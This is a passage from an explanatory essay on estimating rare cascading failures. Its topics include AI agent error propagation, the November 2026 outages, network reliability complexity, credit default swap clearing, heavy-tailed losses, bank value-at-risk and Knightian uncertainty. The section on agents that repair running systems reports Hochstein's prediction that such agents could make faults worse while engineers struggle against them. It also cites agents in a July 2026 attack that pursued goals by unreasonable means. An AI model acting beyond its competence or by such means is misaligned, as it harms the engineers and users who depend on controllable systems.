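REPA is much better than direct regression at ordering the conditions but only slightly better at predicting the size of each effect (an error of 0.23 against 0.25). Rank correlation measures only order, so it would stay the same if every prediction were ten times too high. Yu and colleagues saw this difference when they extended the test to ten subjects. The rank correlation was high for questions about both DNA (0.93) and photosynthesis (0.82), but the average error was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis, on a scale from 0 to 1.

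As Yu and colleagues state, even a perfect prediction of the size would not give the probability of failure. REPA measures how much an answer changes once an error is present, but a changed answer can still be right, and the error may rarely occur. Suppose one version of the insurer's workflow lets 60% of planted errors through to the customer and another lets through 30%. The first version can still send out fewer wrong decisions if its agents make fewer errors. If they make such errors on one claim in 1,000, and the agents in the second version make them on one in 100, then out of 10,000 claims the first version sends out 6 wrong decisions and the second sends out 30.

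Doubling the first change in REPA's equations always doubles the predicted final change, so the method also cannot show a sudden collapse, such as the threshold at which two interdependent networks go from 37% working to nothing. It follows only one question at a time, whereas the insurer's large failure consists of 1,000 wrong decisions on the same day.

### The outages of November 2026

Researchers who plant an error know where a failure began, but investigators of a failure in a live system have to work that out. In November 2026, they were doing so publicly. Within about a week of the nationwide ground stop, Microsoft's email service failed, some JPMorgan Chase customers could not use their accounts, and United Airlines delayed departures. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing to the failures.

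*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports the causes the companies gave. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, along with increased traffic and reduced server capacity, which overwhelmed its servers during recovery. Chase blamed a bug in its own software that delayed payments to and from other banks, and United cited only a technology problem. Experts told Walker that hacking did not appear to be involved.

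Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, considers these ordinary cascading failures, a decades-old phenomenon that has "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". Fong-Jones compares them to a broken traffic light that backs cars up into the surrounding streets until the whole area is jammed. Microsoft's account fits that description well.

Others see AI as an indirect cause of the failures. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, so organisations are hurrying to repair old software before attackers can exploit it. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a report in The Washington Sun that experts blame most of the failures on attempts to fix flaws that AI had identified. Engineers also write code faster with AI, which leaves reviewers with more code to check. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State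 University, told Walker that organisations are cutting out cross-checks, tests and safeguards to go faster and spend less.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Fong-Jones mostly describes how a failure spreads once it has begun, while Woods describes why nobody stopped it earlier. Both accounts could apply to the same incident, such as an ordinary cascade started by a hurried patch.

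It is also unclear whether the number of outages was unusual. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would be typical. If major outages happened independently at the typical rate, about one week in nine would have three or more. John Herrman of New York magazine, whom Mathis quotes, calls the cluster a "lumpy coincidence" but also expects such outages to become routine.

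Investigators would need the record of the change that triggered an outage to determine what part AI played. That record would have to show who or what wrote the change, whether it fixed a flaw that AI had found, and which tests it passed or skipped. Microsoft's bug was months old, so AI's part in creating the bug might differ from its part in the reduced capacity. Investigators can't determine any of this from the companies' brief explanations, and United's is consistent with every view of AI's role.

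Testing the broader claim that checks are eroding requires knowing how many outages occur per software change. Suppose a company used to make 10,000 changes a month, five of which caused outages. If it now makes 20,000 changes and ten cause outages, its checks are as good as before, and AI has contributed only by increasing the number of changes. If 20 cause outages, each change has become twice as risky. Comparing AI-written and human-written changes of similar size, made to similar systems, would then show whether the code or the reviewing caused the increase. If outages mostly began with traffic surges or broken hardware, and no more often than before, Fong-Jones would be right. The evidence the companies have given best supports the ordinary explanation for Microsoft, but it doesn't settle the causes at Chase and United.

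### Agents that repair running systems

AI could also change what happens after a failure starts. The software entrepreneur Boris Tane has proposed that agents, instead of engineers, respond first to alarms and call a person only when they encounter something new. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, responded in August 2026 with *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, published on Surfing Complexity.

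Hochstein expects the agents to fix many problems, but to do so they need permission to change the system without asking, which makes them part of its controls. A controller that can handle many situations has to be complex, and a complex controller is hard to understand when it goes wrong. Hochstein worries about an incident in which the agents do not recognise that a problem is beyond them, try to repair it and make it worse. Engineers would then face both the original fault and the effects of the failed repairs, and might have to work against agents that were still making changes. Hochstein thinks the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 adds to this concern, because the agents involved pursued their goals by means that no reasonable colleague would have used.

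This is a prediction, and Hochstein cites no case of it happening. If it is right, ordinary reliability figures could improve while the risk of a large failure grew. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, each lasting an hour, for 100 hours of disruption. Agents then fix 99 of them in five minutes each and turn the last into a 40-hour outage. The total falls to about 48 hours, but the worst incident is 40 times as long as before. The 99 successes would be weak evidence about the hundredth incident, because it was the one the agents could not handle. One reader of the post adds that automatic repairs can hide the underlying fault, which would also keep it out of the records analysts use to estimate failure rates.

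Companies could test for this by deliberately breaking a copy of a system and comparing runs in which the agents are allowed to act with matched runs in which they can only advise. They would measure how often the agents made the system worse. Such a test would cover only the faults that somebody thought to introduce, and Hochstein's scenario begins with a fault that nobody had anticipated.

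## When the system is known but the answer cannot be computed

An analyst may be unable to finish the calculation even with a complete map of the system, correct failure rates, and a correct model of how each failure affects the other parts. The most obvious reason is that there are too many combinations of failures.

A system of 1,000 parts has about 166 million sets of three parts that could fail together and about 8.25 trillion sets of five. If a computer takes a millisecond to work out the effects of each combined failure, it needs 46 hours for the sets of three and 261 years for the sets of five. The analyst can't skip the larger sets just because each one is unlikely. If every part is independently out of service on one day in 1,000, any particular five are out together on one day in a thousand trillion. But because there are so many sets of five, at least five parts are out on about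 one day in 270.

### Counting every state of a network

One of the simplest questions about a network is whether two of its parts can still reach each other. Suppose three control centres are joined in a triangle by three links, each of which independently works 90% of the time. Two centres can communicate if the direct link works, or if it fails and both other links work, so the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9², or 98.1%. Three links have only eight possible states, but each extra link doubles the number. A network with 300 links has about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

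Analysts have many shortcuts, but nobody has found one that works quickly on every network. *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* (1979), by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, gives a reason to doubt that one exists. It shows that calculating this probability exactly is *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp P complete"). The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. Network reliability can be calculated by counting in this way. If every link works half the time, all states are equally likely, so the reliability is the number of states in which the two parts are connected divided by the total number of states. For the triangle, this is five out of eight.

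"Complete" means that every other problem in #P can be translated into this one. A fast exact method for all networks would therefore also solve every other counting problem in the class, including many that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve quickly. "Fast" here means in *polynomial time*, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube.

Valiant's result is about the worst case, but *A Survey of Network Reliability and Domination Theory* points out that fast exact methods exist for networks with special structures. The insurer's fault tree is an easy case because each agent appears only once, so the analyst can combine the probabilities from the bottom up. If the same part appeared in several branches, the branches would no longer be independent, and the analyst might have to consider every combination of working and failed shared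 parts.

### What the proofs of 2026 changed

AI systems proved several major results about hard problems in late 2026, so an analyst might ask whether this obstacle still stands. Many computer scientists had assumed that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time, meaning that each added variable multiplies the work by some fixed factor. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that takes less than exponential time and also counts the solutions.

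OpenAI's version, at least, has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this version still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store an input that large.

A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture more closely related to network reliability. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. According to Bodlaender and Wolle, Mark Jerrum had already shown that the probability that a damaged network stays connected, written as a formula in the failure probabilities of its links, is among the hardest formulas in the class VNP. Together, these results imply that no fixed plan of additions and multiplications can give the reliability of every network in a polynomial number of steps.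 According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the proofs show that the number of steps must grow faster than any polynomial, but not that it must grow exponentially.

The proofs don't cover methods that go beyond adding and multiplying, although computers can also compare numbers, work on individual digits and choose the next step from the result. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says that it is still unknown whether #P problems can be solved in polynomial time. A method that solved them would also prove that P = NP, because counting a puzzle's solutions shows whether it has any. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reports speculation that AI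 companies are withholding breakthroughs, but also notes that a proof of P = NP might not provide a usable shortcut. Analysts have faster computers than they did in 1979, but they still have no known polynomial-time method for these problems.

### What simulation can find

The analyst usually doesn't need an exact answer. A computer can draw a random state for every part, work out what happens, and repeat this many times. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of the estimated probability is at most half a percentage point, whether the system has ten parts or a million. That is accurate enough for many decisions. Bodlaender and Wolle cite a proof that even approximating network reliability is #P-hard, but the difficulty comes from having to reach any accuracy requested.

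Simulating the system thousands of times isn't enough to estimate the probability of a rare cascade. If a cascade has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run, there is a 99% chance that it won't occur in any of 10,000 runs. The standard error falls to a tenth of the estimate only after about 100 cascades, which take 100 million runs on average.

The insurer's event tree gave one large failure about every 11 years, or one day in 4,000. To see 100 of them, the analyst would have to simulate 400,000 days. With 10,000 claims a day and five agents, that would take at least 20 billion calls to the language model and cost $20 million at a tenth of a cent per call. The analyst could replace the agents with a table of error rates and finish in minutes, but the simulation would then include only the dependences the analyst had put in the table.

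An approach that takes less computation is to make failures more common in the simulation than they really are, then give each one less weight in the estimate to compensate, as Angell and colleagues did for harmful answers. This works well if the analyst knows what leads to failure. Suppose that half of the insurer's large failures begin with changed hospital forms and half with an unusual combination of late referrals and a long queue. If the analyst simulates extra form changes but leaves the other causes at their natural rates, the runs will probably contain no failures of the second kind. The estimate will then be about half the true value, but it will look precise because repeated simulations give similar results.

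### Debts that depend on other banks' defaults

Simulation also requires that the computer can finish even a single run, which can be a problem in banking. After a shock, some banks can't pay their debts in full, so their creditors receive less and may be unable to pay their own debts. To *clear* the network, the analyst must find a *recovery rate* (the fraction of debts paid) for every bank such that all the payments are consistent with one another.

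This is easy with ordinary debts. The analyst first assumes that everyone pays in full, then lowers the rates of banks that can't, then those of banks that were relying on their payments. The corrections only lower rates, and algorithms can find the answer in polynomial time.

A *credit default swap* (CDS) is a contract whose seller pays the buyer if a third party fails to repay its debts. The more the third party's creditors lose, the more the seller must pay. With these contracts, one bank's failure can make a second bank poorer and a third richer. Lowering one recovery rate may require raising another, which may remove the reason for lowering the first, so the simple procedure no longer works.

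Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017), in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, prove that finding even approximately consistent payments is *PPAD-complete* when the permitted error is small. Such problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find it in every case. Solving one is like looking for the end of a path that never branches or returns to itself. The path must end, but it may be too long to follow step by step.

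*Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (Čertík, October 2026) proves that the problem stays PPAD-hard for permitted errors below about 0.253 and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for errors above about 0.283. With an error of 0.283, a bank that should repay 60% of its debts, given what the others pay, could appear in the answer as repaying anything from 32% to 88%. That is too rough for an analyst who wants to know which banks would fail next. As with network reliability, these are worst cases, and Čertík also identifies classes of networks where better approximations are easy to compute.

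Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby (2024) note in *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks* that the problem typically has several solutions, and may have none if bankruptcy itself costs money. If the same shock can leave a bank either solvent or bankrupt, the probability of default has no single value until someone specifies how the banks would reach one solution or the other.

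### A ten per cent error in one contract

Even in a network small enough to solve by hand, the answer can be too sensitive to use. This case adapts an example from *Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives* (2023). Two banks each have assets of $99 million and owe $100 million to ordinary creditors. Each has also sold an outside investor a swap on the other bank, with a face value of $100 million.

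Without the swaps, the creditors would lose 1%. With them, each bank owes extra money because the other is short, which makes its own shortage worse and raises what the other owes. Let *c* be the shortfall in each bank's assets as a fraction of $100 million, *s* the face value of each swap on the same scale, and *x* the fraction that creditors lose. The payments are consistent when

(1 − *x*)(1 + *sx*) = 1 − *c*

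The left side is a bank's total debts multiplied by the fraction it pays, and the right side is its assets. With *s* = 1, the equation simplifies to *x* = √*c*, so a shortfall of 1% causes a loss of 10%. Each bank ends up owing $110 million and paying 90% of it, which uses up its $99 million in assets.

Now suppose the analyst is unsure of the size of the swaps and wants to know how likely creditors are to lose at least 10% next year. The two banks' assets will be equal in value, and the analyst correctly expects that value to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of $101 million and a standard deviation of $1 million.

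| Face value of each swap | Creditors' loss if assets are $99 million | Assets at which creditors lose 10% | Chance of losing at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 6.4% | $98.1 million | 0.2% |
| $100 million | 10.0% | $99.0 million | 2.3% |
| $110 million | 15.1% | $99.9 million | 13.6% |

A 10% error about the contracts changes the calculated probability of a serious default about twelvefold in one direction and sixfold in the other. *The price of complexity in financial networks* (Stefano Battiston and colleagues, 2016) argues more generally that small errors about the contracts between institutions can cause large errors in the probability of systemic default.

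The same two banks also show how a network can have two solutions. Suppose the swaps are worth $110 million each and both banks have exactly $100 million. In one solution, neither bank fails and nobody loses anything. In the other, both banks fail and their creditors lose 9.1%, because each bank's failure makes the other owe $10 million on its swap.

I chose numbers that make the example sensitive to errors in the data. For small losses, *s* acts much like the branching ratio, since each dollar of loss per $100 owed at one bank adds about *s* dollars to the debts of the other. If the swaps had a face value of only $10 million, a 10% error in that figure would change the creditors' loss by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Rough data is therefore enough for some networks, but to tell whether a particular network is one of them, a regulator needs to know roughly how large the contracts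 are and who has sold them to whom.

### Averages that do not settle

Sometimes the analyst has a manageable calculation and exact records, but not enough events to estimate the average loss. Suppose that serious failures at insurers using AI agents each cost at least $1 million, and that the chance of one costing more than *x* million dollars follows a power law:

P(cost > *x*) = *x*^(−α)

The average cost is the sum of this probability over all values of *x*. The first million contributes 1, because every failure costs at least that much. The rest contributes 1/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, so the average is α/(α − 1). If α is 1.1, the average is $11 million. If α is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit, so the average is infinite.

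For α = 1.1, the next table shows how much of the $11 million comes from failures small enough to appear routinely in a record of a given length.

| Failures on record | Cost exceeded once, on average, in a record this long | Contribution of smaller failures to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $66 million | $3.8 million |
| 1,000 | $534 million | $5.1 million |
| 10,000 | $4.3 billion | $6.2 million |
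| 1,000,000 | $285 billion | $7.9 million |

When the tail exponent α is 1.1, more than half of the true average comes from failures so large that a record of 1,000 failures should contain only about one. If the record contains none, the observed average will be far too low. If it contains an especially large one, the average may double. For quantities without a heavy tail, 100 times as much data makes an average about ten times as accurate. With α = 1.1, the same improvement takes 100 billion times as much data. Even with the exponent of 1.31 that Nesti and colleagues found for large American blackouts, it takes about 17,000 times as much.

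The largest failure on record is a poor guide too. If costs are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, the next 1,000 failures have an even chance of including one larger than any in the last 1,000. The tail of the distribution determines how far the new record is likely to exceed the old one. With α = 1.1, a failure that breaks the record has a 47% chance of costing at least twice as much as the old record and an 8% chance of costing at least ten times as much. These chances are the same whether the old record was $5 million or $5 billion. With a normal distribution, a value that breaks a record of four standard deviations above the mean has about a one in 50 billion chance of being at least twice as far above the mean.

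An analyst could estimate α and calculate the average from the formula instead of averaging the records. This makes better use of the data, but when α is close to 1, the result is very sensitive to small errors in α. An estimate from 100 failures has a standard error of about 10%, so if the true value is 1.1, the estimate could easily be 1.21 or 0.99. At 1.21 the average cost is $5.8 million, and at 0.99 it is infinite.

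Real losses have limits, since no insurer can lose more than it owns. If no failure could cost more than $1 billion, the average would be about $6 million, and much less of it would depend on events that nobody has seen. But this helps only if the limit still holds during a cascade. A cap on each payment does not limit the total loss if thousands of payments go wrong together.

### Value-at-risk in 2007 and 2008

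Banks had far more data than most people who estimate rare losses. Their standard measure, *value-at-risk* (VaR), is the trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1% or 5%. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large American banks. Three used historical simulation, in which a bank calculates what its current investments would have gained or lost on each day of a past period. The five banks used periods of one to five years, averaging about three. Three years have about 750 trading days, so the 1% VaR is roughly the eighth-worst daily result.

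Before June 2007, the banks' losses almost never exceeded their VaR, which was on average about twice as large as it needed to be. During the crisis that followed, losses exceeded VaR significantly more than 1% of the time at every bank, and the days when this happened came in clusters. Over the whole period, though, the share of days with such losses was statistically consistent with 1% at four of the five banks. A supervisor who checked only that overall rate could have concluded that those four banks' models worked.

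Banks elsewhere had similar trouble. A bank's daily losses should exceed an accurate 1% VaR two or three times a year. Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reports that the Swiss bank UBS announced 16 such days in 2007, its first since 1998. If the days were independent and the model were accurate, the chance of 16 or more in a full year would be about one in 100 million. Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses".

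In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008, *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*). Under a normal distribution, the chance of a loss that large on any given day is about 3 in 10^138. The next table compares the normal distribution with a heavy-tailed distribution of the same standard deviation (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, whose tail follows a power law with α = 3).

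| How often a loss is exceeded | Normal distribution | Heavy-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 20 | 1.6 standard deviations | 1.4 |
| 1 day in 100 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 3.7 | 12.8 |

The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary bad days. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* tested a popular method based on the normal distribution against four years of prices for 30 large American companies. The method performed satisfactorily at the 95% confidence level, which helped make it a standard, but it underestimated risk at higher confidence levels.

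Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that such extreme events are mostly evidence against the model used to calculate their probability. One example is the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998 after what at least two of its partners called a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. The chance of such a loss is about 1 in 10^23 under a normal distribution and about 1 in 4,800 under the heavy-tailed distribution in the table. Someone who had favoured the normal distribution by a million to one should, after one such loss, favour the heavy-tailed one by about 27 trillion to one.

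But heavy tails do not fully explain Goldman's experience. The heavy-tailed distribution in the table would produce a 25-standard-deviation loss about once in 290 years of trading. Several such losses in a row would still be practically impossible if the days were independent. It is much more likely that markets had become more volatile and the models' volatility estimates were still too low. O'Brien and Szerszen found evidence for this when they tried a method called GARCH, which raises its volatility forecast soon after large gains or losses. During the crisis, losses still exceeded the GARCH VaR too often, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own VaR, and no longer in clusters.

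Even an accurate VaR doesn't measure how much a bank loses on days when losses exceed it. The usual remedy is *expected shortfall*, the average loss on those days. When O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it from the banks' trading records, their estimates were reasonably close before the crisis but imprecise and too low during it. Estimating the average loss on the worst 1% of days takes more data than estimating the 1% threshold to the same accuracy, and three years of trading contain only seven or eight such days.

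## When no probability can be justified

The banks' estimates were wrong in 2007, but the banks had data from hundreds of trading days. In the insurer's event tree, the analyst assumed that the first agent would misread one new hospital form in 20, although nobody had watched the agent handle a changed form. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have disagreed for a century about whether a number like this counts as a probability.

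### Knight's three kinds of probability

The economist Frank Knight (not the John Knight who tested the 27 programs) set out the problem in a book about why businesses make profits. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguishes three ways of arriving at a probability:

- **A priori probability** comes from calculation. A perfect die has six equally likely faces, so the chance of a six is one in six, and it would be silly to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out.
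- **Statistical probability** comes from counting. Nobody can calculate from first principles how many buildings will burn down next year, but an insurance company can look at how many burned in past years.
- **Estimates** are judgments about cases that nobody has a valid basis for grouping with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The decision is so unusual that there are too few similar ones to count.

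The manufacturer can still form an opinion and feel more or less confident in it. Knight thought this confidence looks like a probability, because people express it as a fraction, but that treating it as an objective probability is "meaningless and fatally misleading". In the next chapter, Knight reserves "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. Economists now call the second kind *Knightian uncertainty*.

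The difference matters because a business can turn a measurable risk into an ordinary cost. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they add the loss to the price. The owner of one building can't do the same with fire, but a company that insures thousands of buildings can. Neither method works for a loss that can't be grouped with similar cases.

Knight saw "all gradations" between statistical probabilities and pure estimates, because no two buildings are exactly alike and every event resembles some others. *Risk, uncertainty and prophet* (Rakow, 2023) notes that people commonly credit him with a simpler division between known chances and unmeasurable ones. An analyst can always find a group of similar cases by being lenient about what counts as similar. Yesterday's 10,000 claims are a good guide to today's routine errors. Other insurers' experience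 with changed forms would be a weaker guide to this insurer's, because they may use different models and checks. For a day on which five connected agents send out 1,000 wrong decisions, the analyst might have to group the insurer with banks, airlines and power grids, and the resulting rate would mean very little.

John Maynard Keynes reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921. He defined probability as a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it. Some of these relations have no numerical value, and sometimes nobody can tell which of two conclusions is more probable. Keynes also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence, which is roughly the amount of evidence. Ten tests of an agent with one failure and 10,000 tests with 1,000 failures both suggest a 10% failure rate,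 but the second set has far more weight. In 1937 Keynes wrote "We simply do not know" about matters with no calculable probability, such as the price of copper in 20 years' time.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg showed that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently, even in a simple game. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player draws one ball, after betting on its color, and wins $100 if the bet is correct.

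| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People usually prefer A to B, and D to C. In both cases they take the bet whose odds they know.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities that a player gives to red, black and yellow. Preferring A to B implies that *r* > *b*. Preferring D to C implies that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first inequality. A dislike of gambling doesn't explain the pattern, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

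If an engineer tells an insurer that a relief valve and a new AI agent each have a one in three chance of failing this year, the insurer may reasonably feel it has learned more about the valve. Ellsberg's players act as though that difference matters, but their behavior doesn't settle whether it should.

### The case for naming a number anyway

The opposing view is that anyone who has to act can be treated as having probabilities, whatever the evidence. Knight partly conceded this when he accepted that someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, and has to bet on a color, would have to act as if the chances were equal.

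Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, and that their bets reveal it. Bruno de Finetti developed the idea independently. Suppose an analyst names prices at which they will either buy or sell two tickets. One pays $1 if the insurer has a large failure next year, and the other pays $1 if it does not. If the analyst prices the tickets at 40 and 70 cents, someone can sell the analyst both for $1.10, and the analyst will get back only $1 whatever happens. If the prices add up to 90 cents, someone can buy both from the analyst and collect $1. The analyst avoids a certain loss only if the prices add up to $1. Similar arguments produce the other rules of probability.

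Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the theory its best-known form in 1954. He listed conditions that a reasonable person's choices should meet, then proved that anyone who meets them acts as though they had a single probability for every event and chose the option whose outcomes they value most on average. One condition, the *sure-thing principle*, is that a case in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. In Ellsberg's game, A and B both lose on yellow, while C and D both win on it. Yellow should therefore not affect either choice, and a player who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

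The practical version of this argument is harder to dismiss than the one about tickets. Suppose the insurer could prevent a $10 million failure by paying $200,000 a year for extra human checks. If it cares only about average cost, paying makes sense only if the yearly chance of such a failure is above 2%. A manager who insists that nobody can know the chance still has to pay or refuse, and either choice implies a view about whether it is above 2%. It seems better to think about the chance openly than to leave that view unstated.

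Evidence also suggests that people can estimate the chances of one-off events. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence services' research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast events such as elections, wars and changes of government. The best forecasters on the most successful team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, were well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. Knight had anticipated this method when he suggested that, if no other decision resembles the manufacturer's, an observer can group the manufacturer's past judgments and see how often they were right.

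### Small worlds and rare events

Savage meant the theory for *small worlds*, in which people can list in advance everything relevant that might happen and what each of their options would then lead to. Savage wrote that applying it to a whole life would be ridiculous, and that nobody could strictly apply it even to a game of chess or a picnic. The insurer's choice between two ways of checking routine claims may be a small enough world, but a choice about whether to let its agents deal with other companies' agents probably isn't. By Ellsberg's account, Savage was also among the people who kept to the usual choices in such games after seeing that those choices broke the rules.

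The arguments about betting and choice show only that a person's probabilities should be consistent with one another. One analyst can give a large failure a one in ten chance and another a one in ten million chance, and both can be consistent. The manager's decision to pay for the extra checks doesn't reveal much either, since it is compatible with any probability from 2% to 100%.

The tournament evidence is more useful, but it is little help with low probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 500 unrelated events a one in 1,000 chance. The chance that none of them will happen is 61% if the forecaster is right, and 95% if the true chance of each is one in 10,000. A record with no events therefore hardly helps to distinguish between the two, although the difference would change an insurance premium tenfold.

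The usual scoring rule, the *Brier score*, also barely registers the difference. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores practically zero. The gap between the scores for forecasts of 30% and 20% is 0.05, or 500 times as large. Forecasters could therefore win such a tournament without being able to tell a one in 100 event from a one in 10,000 event. Their success is a good reason to ask them whether a regulator will approve the insurer's agents next year, but a weak reason to trust them on a cascade that nobody has seen.

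### Ranges instead of single numbers

A compromise is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who thinks the chance of a model producing inaccurate information is between 25% and 50%, which means at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one. Statisticians call such a range an *imprecise* or *interval probability*. Its width reflects what the evaluator doesn't know, so more evidence may narrow it. The model's answers would still be random even if the evaluator knew the error rate exactly. The paper also recommends that evaluators say whether the knowledge behind a range is strong, moderate or weak, which is close to what Keynes meant by weight.

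De Finetti's argument about tickets also doesn't rule out ranges, because it depends on the assumption that people will buy and sell at the same price. An analyst who puts the chance of a large failure between 1% and 10% can offer to buy the $1 ticket for 1 cent or sell it for 10 cents, and decline to trade at prices in between. Nobody can make a certain profit from those offers.

To choose between options, the analyst also needs a rule for using the range. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known one in 1989. Under the *maxmin rule*, the analyst works out the average result of each option under every probability in the range, takes the lowest of these averages, and chooses the option for which that lowest average is highest:

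value of an option = the minimum, over all probabilities in the range, of its average result

In Ellsberg's game, where the chance of drawing black could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, this rule makes bet A worth $33, B $0, C $33 and D $67. It therefore ranks A above B and D above C, which matches the choices that no single probability could explain.

However, the rule makes the decision depend entirely on the top of the range. If the insurer puts the chance of its $10 million failure between 0.1% and 5%, the worst average loss is $500,000 a year, so it buys the extra checks for $200,000. If it lowers the top of the range to 1%, the worst average loss is $100,000 and it doesn't buy them. The analyst who couldn't justify a single probability therefore still has to justify the top of the range, which usually has the least evidence behind it.

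Widening the range of probabilities to be safe can prevent an analyst from learning from evidence. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a new model has a hidden fault and starts by allowing every probability strictly between zero and one. Each test result raises or lowers all those probabilities, but they still fill the whole range afterwards, so the analyst never learns how likely the fault is, however many tests are run.

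### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Sometimes an analyst reports a very small and precise number with no range at all. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a careful reader should usually replace it with a larger one. A risk report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The reader wants the probability of the disaster, including the possibility that the argument is flawed. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

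P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report gives the chance of a disaster as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and that, if it is, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

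A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Good scientists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

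Their main example comes from particle physics, where people worried that a collider might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started, two researchers found a flaw. The analysis had relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected bound was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula must include a separate probability of disaster when the argument fails.

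*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance that someone miscopied a figure in the calculation is higher than that.

A mistake in a risk calculation could also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. For an estimate of 30%, that is as plausible as the true risk being higher, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and too low by far more. The argument of Ord and colleagues might itself be flawed, but they reply that even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

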